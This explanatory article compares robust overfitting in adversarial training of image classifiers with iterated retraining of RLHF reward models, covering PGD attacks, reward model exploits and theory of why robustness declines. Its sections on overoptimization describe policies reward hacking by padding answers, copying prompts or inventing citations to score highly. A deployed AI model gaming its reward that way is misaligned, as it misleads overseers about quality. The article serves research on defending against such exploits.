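# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and its analogue in iterated reward model retraining

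## How adversarial training and reward model retraining work

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine learning model harder to fool. During training, an automatic search looks for inputs on which the model currently fails, and the model then trains on those inputs with the correct answers attached. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, because changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong category.

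Developers of language models do something similar with reward models. A reward model learns from people's preference judgements to score a language model's responses, and these scores then guide the language model's further training. Training for a high score tends to uncover exploits, which are types of poor response that score highly. Developers can collect the exploits, mark them as bad, and retrain the reward model.

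It is unclear whether a model that trains on its own failures becomes robust in general or only learns the failures it was shown. Image classifiers have a well-known problem called robust overfitting. With long training, the classifier gets worse at resisting attacks on unseen images while it keeps getting better at resisting them on its training images. Researchers disagree about whether retrained reward models have a comparable problem, and the answer depends partly on the details of how reward model retraining differs from adversarial training.

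### Training a classifier on attacks against itself

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model give a wrong answer or score. For image classifiers, the standard method takes an ordinary photograph and slightly raises or lowers every colour value, up to a limit written ε. A common limit is 8/255, which means 8 units on the 0 to 255 scale that image files usually use for colour values. The result still looks like the same photograph, so the original label is still correct.

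Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of adversarial training into one formula. With the limit just described, it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, and $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the images the classifier might be given. The change to the image is $\delta$, and the condition under "max" keeps the change to each colour value, $\delta_i$, within the limit. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss small even under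 that change. If the loss stays small for every allowed change, no allowed attack fools the classifier.

In practice, training approximates the formula in two ways. First, it is impossible to average over all possible images, so training sums over a finite set of them, as in the objective that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) give in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The weights can therefore fit attacked versions of those particular images. Second, no one can reliably find the exact worst change for a deep network, so training replaces the maximum with the result of an approximate search.

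The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For each colour value in the image, the gradient of the loss shows whether raising that value would make the loss larger or smaller. PGD moves every value a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction and then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\right)$$

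On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, Rice and colleagues run PGD for ten steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. Suppose a grey pixel has the value 120 in the original photograph. The search starts from a random offset within the limit, say +7, which puts the pixel at 127. If the gradient for this pixel is +0.03, brightening it would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the offset a full step, from +7 to +9. That exceeds the limit, so the offset is clipped to +8 and the pixel ends at 128. With a gradient of −0.03, the offset would have dropped to +5 and the pixel to 125. PGD updates all pixels at once, then recomputes the gradient on the altered image before the next step.

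The training program then updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent, using the attacked image and the original label. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at a worst-case input is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD only approximates the worst case, so the theorem motivates the procedure but does not prove that it works.

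Training uses each attacked image once and discards it. On the next pass through the data (an epoch), PGD attacks the same photograph again, starting from a new random offset and using the network's current weights. Rice and colleagues typically train for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, so their network trains on 200 attacked versions of every photograph. The network has no fixed set of adversarial examples to memorize, although it can still memorize the photographs they came from.

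Robust error is the share of images a classifier gets wrong when each one is attacked using a stated procedure. The result depends on the procedure, because a weak one misses harmful changes that a better one would find, making the robust error look lower than it should.

### Reward models and the policies that train on them

There is no formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Their reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, the score $r$. It trains on the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

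$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, because only the gaps matter. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses unlike any in the comparisons. Those scores depend on how the network generalizes, which leaves many opportunities for exploits.

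The language model that trains to earn a high reward is called the policy, and the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy does not maximize the score alone. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

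The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the logarithm is 4.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty takes 0.46 off the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalized reward, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as typical, explaining that a policy trained on the learned score alone may exploit its errors. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

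*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) states the same idea as a constrained problem, in which the policy maximizes the score subject to an average KL of at most $K$. The policy corresponds to the attacker in adversarial training, and $K$ limits it roughly as ε limits PGD.

The KL budget is a much looser limit than the image limit, which applies to every pixel of every photograph and is small enough to keep the old label correct. The KL budget is an average, so the policy can move a long way on some prompts if it moves little on others, and staying within the budget doesn't ensure that a response is good. The budget also allows a great deal of search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence from the original policy when drawing $n$ responses and keeping the highest-scoring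 one as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For a thousand draws, that is only about 5.9 nats, the unit for KL when the logarithm is natural. They add that small, well-targeted changes can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

### Overoptimization and overfitting

Training a policy against a fixed reward model usually improves its responses at first. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, and training beyond that point is called overoptimization. True quality means quality as judged by people or, in simulated experiments, as scored by a larger gold reward model that stands in for them.

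Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfit model does well on its training data and badly on held-out data, as measured by the same metric. In overoptimization, the policy really does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right metric. Robust overfitting is overfitting in Lambert's sense, because both of its curves show robust error, one on training images and one on unseen images.

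Testing on held-out prompts would reveal ordinary overfitting, but it does not reveal overoptimization. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will also pad them on new prompts, and the reward model will still score them highly, so detecting the problem requires a second judge.

For quality to fall as the score rises, the reward model's errors must have some structure beyond independent random noise, such as a type of response that the model consistently overrates. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case without such structure, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If quality and noise have equal variance, a response that scores two points above the mean has a true quality one point above the mean on average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

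The literature does not keep the terms "overfitting" and "overoptimization" separate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes overoptimization as models overfitting to the reward function. The two are also connected, because a reward model can overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy can then exploit the resulting errors. Lambert lists this overfitting as one of several sources of error.

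### The retraining loop

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to distribution shift, in which the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data. Developers can respond by retraining the reward model. They train a policy, sample its responses, collect judgements on them, add these to the old comparisons, train a new reward model, and repeat the cycle with a new policy. Stiennon and colleagues retrained on all their accumulated comparisons, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same cycle for general instructions.

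In this version, exploits enter the data only when the latest policy happens to produce them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for them deliberately. They train a separate attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores high but a second reward model scores low. They pair each of these with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as better without asking a person, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. Then they train a new reward model and repeat the attack on it.

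Retraining can also stop after one round. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes building about 15,000 pairs from responses saved during one policy's training, adding them to about 30,000 original samples, and training a new reward model on the combined data. This is a frozen exploit set, which is collected once and reused rather than regenerated as the reward model changes.

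| | Adversarial training of image classifiers | Reward model retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Are attacks regenerated? | Yes, at every training step, against the current weights | Between rounds at most; the exploits stay frozen while the reward model trains |
| Passes over the data | Many, typically 200 for Rice and colleagues on CIFAR-10 | Few, about one to five |
| What bounds the attacker? | A hard limit on every pixel | Usually a KL penalty or budget, which is an average |
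| Who supplies the labels? | Nobody new; the photograph keeps its old label | People, a gold reward model or an automatic rule |
| Does the model start again? | No, the same weights keep training | Usually yes, from the same base language model, on old and new data together |

The number of passes is low because, as Ouyang and colleagues warn, a reward model tends to overfit after a single epoch. Wolf and colleagues nevertheless train theirs for five epochs, as do Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Starting again "from scratch" means discarding the previous round's reward model and going back to a pretrained language model, not randomizing all the weights.

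These differences make it hard to predict from results on images how reward models will behave. A slow decline like robust overfitting has less time to develop in a run of a few passes, but exploits that stay the same throughout training should be easier to memorize than attacks that PGD rebuilds every time. Reward model retraining can also introduce wrong labels. A photograph of a cat is still correctly labeled "cat" after an attack, but a response that two reward models disagree about may be good, and an automatic rule that marks it as bad then trains the new reward model on an error.

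### Three tests of a defence

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that repeat the prompt. When the prompt is a question about the boiling point of water on top of Mount Everest, the plain answer, "About 70 °C", scores 1.5, while an answer that copies out the question and then calls it a fascinating topic scores 3. The developers collect a thousand answers that open by copying the prompt, pair each with a plain answer marked as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs. They can check whether this worked in at least three ways.

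One test is to try unseen inputs under the same attack. The developers take prompts that were not in the retraining data, write answers that copy these prompts in the same way as before, and check that plain answers now score higher than the copying ones. If they do not, the reward model has learned something about the thousand retraining prompts but little about repetition.

Another test is to run a fresh attack on the defended model. The developers train a new policy against the retrained reward model and look at what it writes. The new policy might reword the question instead of copying it, or put the copy at the end of the answer instead of the start. A reward model could penalize every opening copy on every new prompt and still give high scores to either of these. A good result is only as reliable as the search for exploits was thorough, because a short or clumsy search will find little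 in any model.

The last test is to try a new kind of exploit that is unrelated to repetition, such as invented citations that earn extra credit. Developers can set this up by keeping one kind of exploit out of the retraining data and testing on it afterwards. A fresh attack may also find a new kind of exploit, so one experiment can bear on both questions. The questions are still separate, because a fresh attack can also succeed with a small variation on the old exploit.

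The same tests apply to image classifiers. Attacking unseen photographs with the PGD settings from training counts as the same attack because the step size, number of steps and limit stay fixed, even though PGD computes a new change for each photograph against the finished weights. A fresh attack is a search that someone chooses or tunes to defeat a particular defence after that defence is complete. A new kind of attack might rotate the photograph instead of changing its colours.

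Rice and colleagues, who reported the original result, define robust overfitting as a loss of robustness on test images "under the same adversary used during training", though writers often describe it as a failure on new attacks. Rice and colleagues distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network adapts to a weak attack and a stronger one defeats it even on the training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the term as they do, and looks for test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last.

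In the Everest example, a literal counterpart of robust overfitting would be a reward model that learns to mark down copied prompts, then with further training gets worse at this on new prompts while still doing it on the old ones. The more common worry, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* states as an expectation, is that the policy will find other ways to exploit a corrected reward model. The learning curves of image classifiers under a fixed attack do not test this claim, because it concerns fresh attacks and new kinds of exploit.

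## Robustness on unseen images peaks early and then falls

Deep learning researchers commonly train a network for as long as they can. Even after the network fits its training data almost perfectly, its error on new data usually levels off or keeps falling slowly. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training does not follow this pattern. Their evidence comes mainly from learning curves, which plot error after each epoch.

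### Best and final checkpoints

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a common image network, and tracked robust error on training and test images for 200 epochs. At epoch 100, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value. Robust test error dropped immediately and soon reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Over the same period, error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a developer who tracked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

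Robustness also peaked early and then fell on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (a hundred categories instead of ten) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). Rice and colleagues also tried limiting the attack by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. An ℓ2 limit lets the attack concentrate most of its changes in a few pixels.

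| Dataset | Limit on the change | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise in points | Error on unaltered images, best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per pixel | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% to 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% to 11.0% |
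| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% to 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% to 39.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% to 63.2% |

The "best" figure is the lowest test error at any epoch, and the "final" figure is an average over the last five. Picking the lowest point of a noisy curve uses the test images to choose the model and makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Rice and colleagues checked how much this mattered on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, a ResNet-18. They set aside 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint by robust error on those. Its robust error on the test images was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in hindsight, so using the test images to choose the checkpoint accounts for very little of the gap.

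The drop in robustness is largest on ImageNet, but those results are probably the least reliable. Rice and colleagues continued training two released models instead of training their own from scratch, and the curves were so noisy that the final per-pixel figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points. Error on unaltered photographs also rose steeply, which suggests that the models were getting worse in general, not just losing robustness.

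The published version also gives two values for the ImageNet ℓ2 limit, 76/255 in its table and 128/255 in its text, while the preprint's appendix gives 3 (765/255). The appendix is almost certainly right. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues report in *Robustness (Python Library)* that the released model has a robust error of about 49% at a limit of 1 and 65% at a limit of 3. The best robust error in the table, 63.0%, fits a limit of 3 and is far too high for either of the smaller values.

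### The learning rate and the width of the network

The decline in robustness seems to depend more on training for long at a low learning rate than on when the rate drops. On CIFAR-10 the decline closely follows the first drop, which brings the rate to 0.01. The SVHN runs started at 0.01, and their robust error began to rise before the rate changed. With the ℓ2 attack, it was rising after the ninth epoch. The released per-pixel ImageNet model also deteriorated at a constant low rate.

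This would explain why gentler schedules did not help. Rice and colleagues tried four on CIFAR-10: many small reductions over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine decrease, and a cyclic schedule in which the learning rate rises and then falls. Each gave a smoother curve, but robustness still stopped improving or declined once the learning rate was low. These schedules also lost the sudden improvement that follows a sharp drop, so their best checkpoints were worse than the best one from the ordinary schedule. Changing the size of the sharp drop helped a little. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the ResNet-18's best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but robust overfitting still followed.

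A short run can avoid the decline if its length is right. Rice and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs, using a cyclic schedule and a one-step attack that takes less compute. They finished at 53.2% robust error, about the same as the lowest error in a 200-epoch run (53.7%). The network learned too little when trained for fewer epochs and overfitted when trained for more. Reward models usually train for a handful of passes, so they may also avoid the decline, but only if that is the right number for them.

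Widening the network improved its robustness on test images, even though a wider network, like one trained for longer, can fit its training data more closely. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Across the widths that Rice and colleagues tried, robust test error fell, rose and then fell again as the networks grew. This pattern, called double descent, also occurs in ordinary training, where researchers often cite it to explain why very large networks do so well on new data. At every width, however, the final checkpoint did worse on test images than the best checkpoint, and better on training images. Rice and colleagues conclude that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena that can occur together, but they leave open why extra width and longer training have opposite effects.

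### The comparison with TRADES

The peak in robustness had already distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the training loss to balance accuracy on ordinary photographs against robustness. Researchers generally regarded its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training.

Rice and colleagues used plain PGD training on the same network as TRADES, and its best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3% under the same 20-step test attack. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2% and TRADES had 45.0%. When they ran TRADES to the end of the longer schedule, its robust error also rose, to 50.6%.

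Much of this comes from the released TRADES code, which lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops after epoch 76, almost exactly where robustness peaks. The earlier comparison was in effect between TRADES at its peak and plain PGD training well past its peak. Rice and colleagues reported that early stopping could match nearly all the gains newer methods had claimed over plain PGD training until then. They also tried several other remedies for overfitting, and most did no better than early stopping.

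### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Training against a one-step attack can fail in a different way and much faster. The usual one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. It takes far less computation than ten steps of PGD, but it works only if the gradient at the starting point points towards a harmful change.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 and saw accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fall from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches and compared the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the agreement fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse.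 FGSM's single step no longer produced harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images. Accuracy on such images rose from 73% to 80% in the same interval, and robustness measured with a weak three-step version of PGD appeared to improve.

This is catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack exposes even on the training images. Rice and colleagues distinguished it from robust overfitting experimentally. With an FGSM step of 10/255, their network eventually collapsed. A step of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust error on test images still rose slowly from 53.7% to 59.8%.

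Catastrophic overfitting seems less likely when training starts from a pre-trained model. When *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) applied FGSM training to such models, catastrophic overfitting began only at a pixel limit of 12, and even there the gap between FGSM and PGD robustness was only about three points.

Catastrophic overfitting may also have a counterpart in reward models. A retrained reward model might resist the weak search that found the exploits used in its retraining but fail against a new, more thorough attack, and a test on held-out prompts would not reveal this weakness.

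### How general the effect is

Research from 2025 and 2026 treats robust overfitting as normal in adversarial training, though its size depends on the strength of the attack. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a range of limits on how much the attack could change each pixel. The decline in robustness on unseen images was slight at a limit of 2/255 and grew as the limit rose to 8/255. This is consistent with ordinary training, where the limit is zero and such overfitting is usually negligible.

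Above 8/255 the drop in percentage points shrinks again. At 8/255 robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the network still gets right) fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last. At 12/255 it fell from 38.7% to 34.1%, and at 16/255 from 31.3% to 28.1%. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that very strong attacks lessen robust overfitting. But the best robust accuracy is also lower under stronger attacks, which leaves less room for a drop. As a share of that best accuracy, the three losses are about 11%, 12% and 10%, with no clear trend.

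Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does not remove the decline either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested the newer Muon optimizer on CIFAR-10 and counted an image as robust only if it withstood several kinds of attack. Within 10 to 15 epochs, Muon reached 40–44% robust accuracy, while standard gradient descent was still at 25–35%. Robust overfitting still set in late in the Muon runs, and the paper recommends choosing the checkpoint by robust accuracy on held-out images.

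The net change in error also understates how many images lose robustness between checkpoints, because other images gain it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* tracked individual test images and found that 10.21% were robust at the best checkpoint of PGD training but not at the last. For TRADES, the share was 7.32%. The network generally still recognized the unaltered versions of these images at the last checkpoint, but small changes now fooled it.

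Some recent results make the problem look milder than it is. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly small gaps between the best and final checkpoints of many methods. For MART, an established ten-step method, robust error rises from 45.2% at the best checkpoint to 45.6% at the final one. But these runs last 110 epochs and the learning rate first drops at epoch 100, so the decline has only ten epochs to develop, compared with a hundred in the original experiment.

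### Pre-trained language models

The closest published test to the reward model case is *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023). They adversarially trained BERT and DeBERTa, two language models pre-trained on large amounts of text, to classify short texts. The models judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and sorted news articles into four topics. Reward models also start from pre-trained language models.

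Words cannot be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the PGD attacks in these experiments alter embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent words. The altered numbers need not correspond to any real word. Zhu and Rao used three existing training methods of this type, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, each with ten attack steps.

On the film reviews, BERT's robust training loss fell to almost zero within a few epochs. Its robust test loss rose from the start and kept rising for most of the 100 epochs, without the long period of improvement seen on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two losses also opened early with DeBERTa and on the news articles, in runs of about ten epochs. Because a pre-trained language model can fit its training set so quickly, training for only a few passes may protect it from overfitting much less than the image results suggest.

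Zhu and Rao then attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points. BERT trained with FreeLB or TAVAT withstood nearly all of these attacks, so it could resist new alterations of those sentences' embeddings as well as the ones it had trained on. Its robustness fell even on these sentences when the attack ran for more than the ten steps used in training.

One weakness of this evidence is that the main result is about loss, which can rise when error does not. If the network gives a wrong answer and assigns the right one a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.92. If it becomes more confident in the same mistake and that probability drops to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6, although the number of mistakes has not changed. Zhu and Rao's own experiments with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also show that the two measures can be loosely connected.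 Very heavy dropout made the test loss fall over time, but robust accuracy stayed low. Another weakness is that the study used a single run for each setting.

### Causes and new kinds of attack

Zhu and Rao attribute the rising test loss to memorization of the adversarial training data. To test this they used flooding, which stops the training loss from settling near zero. If $J_0$ is the ordinary loss and $b$ is a chosen floor, training minimizes

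$$J = |J_0 - b| + b.$$

Flooding with a floor of 0.1 turns a loss of 0.04 into 0.16, so training pushes the ordinary loss back up towards the floor. Flooding kept the robust test loss low for all three methods and improved robust accuracy under PGD.

This is consistent with memorization but doesn't establish it. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the right answer, so flooding also keeps the network from becoming extremely confident, which alone would lower the loss on its mistakes. Similarly, the image curves show when robustness falls and by how much, but several mechanisms could produce the same curve. Telling them apart requires experiments that change one suspected cause at a time.

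The curves also come from one kind of attack. Zhu and Rao tested their finished models against TextFooler, which replaces words in a sentence. On the film reviews, ordinary BERT kept 7.0% accuracy under this attack. FreeLB training raised that to 8.9%, and adding flooding raised it to 11.9%. With TAVAT, however, flooding reduced accuracy from 14.6% to 11.2% on the film reviews and from 25.6% to 21.1% on the news articles. These differences are small and come from single runs, but flooding made TAVAT less robust to word replacement on both datasets, even though it had removed the rise in TAVAT's PGD test loss.

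## Theory and experiments on the cause of robust overfitting

Robust overfitting may be partly due to a shortage of data. In simple mathematical models, a robust classifier needs many more training examples than an ordinary one, and adversarial training becomes more sensitive to the particular examples it uses the longer it runs. These results don't show what a network learns while its robustness is falling. To find out, researchers have removed training images, softened labels, held the learning rate constant and altered the attack, each time checking whether robustness on unseen images still declined.

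### How much data robust accuracy needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an artificial problem with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta^\star + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The entries of $\theta^\star$ have a typical size of 1, and the noise level $\sigma$ can be as high as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. For a CIFAR image, $d$ is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4. The noise in any one number can therefore obscure the signal, and a classifier has to combine weak evidence from all of them.

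One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Multiplying the example $x$ by its label $y$ gives the weights $w = yx$, and the classifier labels a new example $x'$ by the sign of $w\cdot x'$. The signal adds up across the entries to about $d$, while the noise mostly cancels. If $\sigma$ is small enough relative to $d^{1/4}$, this classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

An attacker can prevent the cancellation by moving every number by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the attack shifts the total by roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$, which exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon\sigma$ is above about 1. Averaging $n$ training examples shrinks the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Resisting the attack then takes roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.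 Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. The number of examples needed satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

For 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4 and $\log d$ about 8.0, so $n$ lies between $6.9\,c\,\varepsilon^2$ and $55.4\,c'\varepsilon^2$. The theorem does not give values for $c$ and $c'$. The upper bound covers attacks up to $\varepsilon=1/4$, where setting both constants to 1 would give a range of 0.4 to 3.5 examples. The formula therefore can't be used to estimate how many photographs a real classifier needs, but it does show how the requirement grows with dimension. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many dimensions require twice as many examples for robust accuracy, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

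The amount of extra training data needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. In a second artificial problem, every entry of the input is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry back to +1 or −1 does not, because a small attack cannot change the rounded value. The handwritten digits in MNIST are similar because they are almost pure black and white. A network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on MNIST reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

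A shortage of data could explain that gap, but the theorem does not include training time, so it cannot explain why robustness rises and then falls.

### Why longer training can widen the gap

Training time does appear in stability bounds, which limit how much a trained network can depend on any single training example. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derive one for the expected gap between robust loss on new data and on training data:

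$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{gen}} \;\le\; L\left(2L_z\varepsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $T$ the number of weight updates and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate at update $t$. The constant $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_z$ bounds how fast the gradient used to update the weights changes with the image.

The terms come from comparing two copies of a network trained on datasets that differ in one image. In ordinary training, under the theorem's assumptions, an update on a shared image never pushes the copies further apart. They separate only when the differing image comes up, about once in $n$ updates, which gives the term $2L/n$. In adversarial training, PGD alters a shared image differently for each copy because their weights differ slightly. Every update can therefore push the copies apart, which gives the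 term $2L_z\varepsilon$. This term accumulates with every step, and more data does not shrink it.

After a very short run, the network has not yet learned enough, and Xiao and colleagues account for this with a term that shrinks as $T$ grows. The combined bound falls and then rises, as robust error on test images does. They cite an earlier bound by Xing and colleagues (2021), which grows with training time but does not contain $\varepsilon$, so it is the same for negligible and strong attacks. When Xiao and colleagues trained at a constant learning rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robustness on test images fell faster when the attack limit was larger, as their own bound suggests.

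The bound is only a partial explanation. The version above assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and an upper bound does not imply that robustness will decline. The bound also fits poorly with the usual schedule of 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001. About 95% of the sum of learning rates accumulates in the first 100 epochs, when robustness is still improving or steady, and the decline occurs during the remaining 5%. As *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, uniform stability also does not depend on the data distribution. It therefore cannot explain why some training images seem to do more harm than others.

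### Memorizing hard images

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network can memorize adversarial examples by replacing the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, which leaves no pattern to learn. PGD training failed to fit the random labels, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. TRADES also trains on unaltered images, and it fitted those first. When the researchers added a similar loss on unaltered images to PGD training and gradually phased it out, PGD training could fit the random labels too. The original failure therefore wasn't due to a lack of capacity, and the researchers attribute it to unstable gradients. The experiment doesn't show that memorization causes robust overfitting when the labels are correct.

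When labels are correct, Dong, Xu and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting comes from one-hot labels, which put all the probability on one category. Some images lie so close to another category that a network should not be certain about their attacked versions, but late in training it memorizes their one-hot labels anyway. Two separately trained networks largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so difficulty seems to be a property of the images. A penalty that kept predictions close to a running average of the network's earlier ones cut the fall in robust accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.0. But the penalty restrains confidence on every image, so this result does not show that the hard images in particular cause the overfitting.

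Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by how often the network correctly classified their attacked versions during training. Removing roughly the lowest-ranked 30% of CIFAR-10 ended robust overfitting in PGD training, while removing images at random did not. A shortage of data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since removing the low-ranked images reduced overfitting even though it made the training set smaller.

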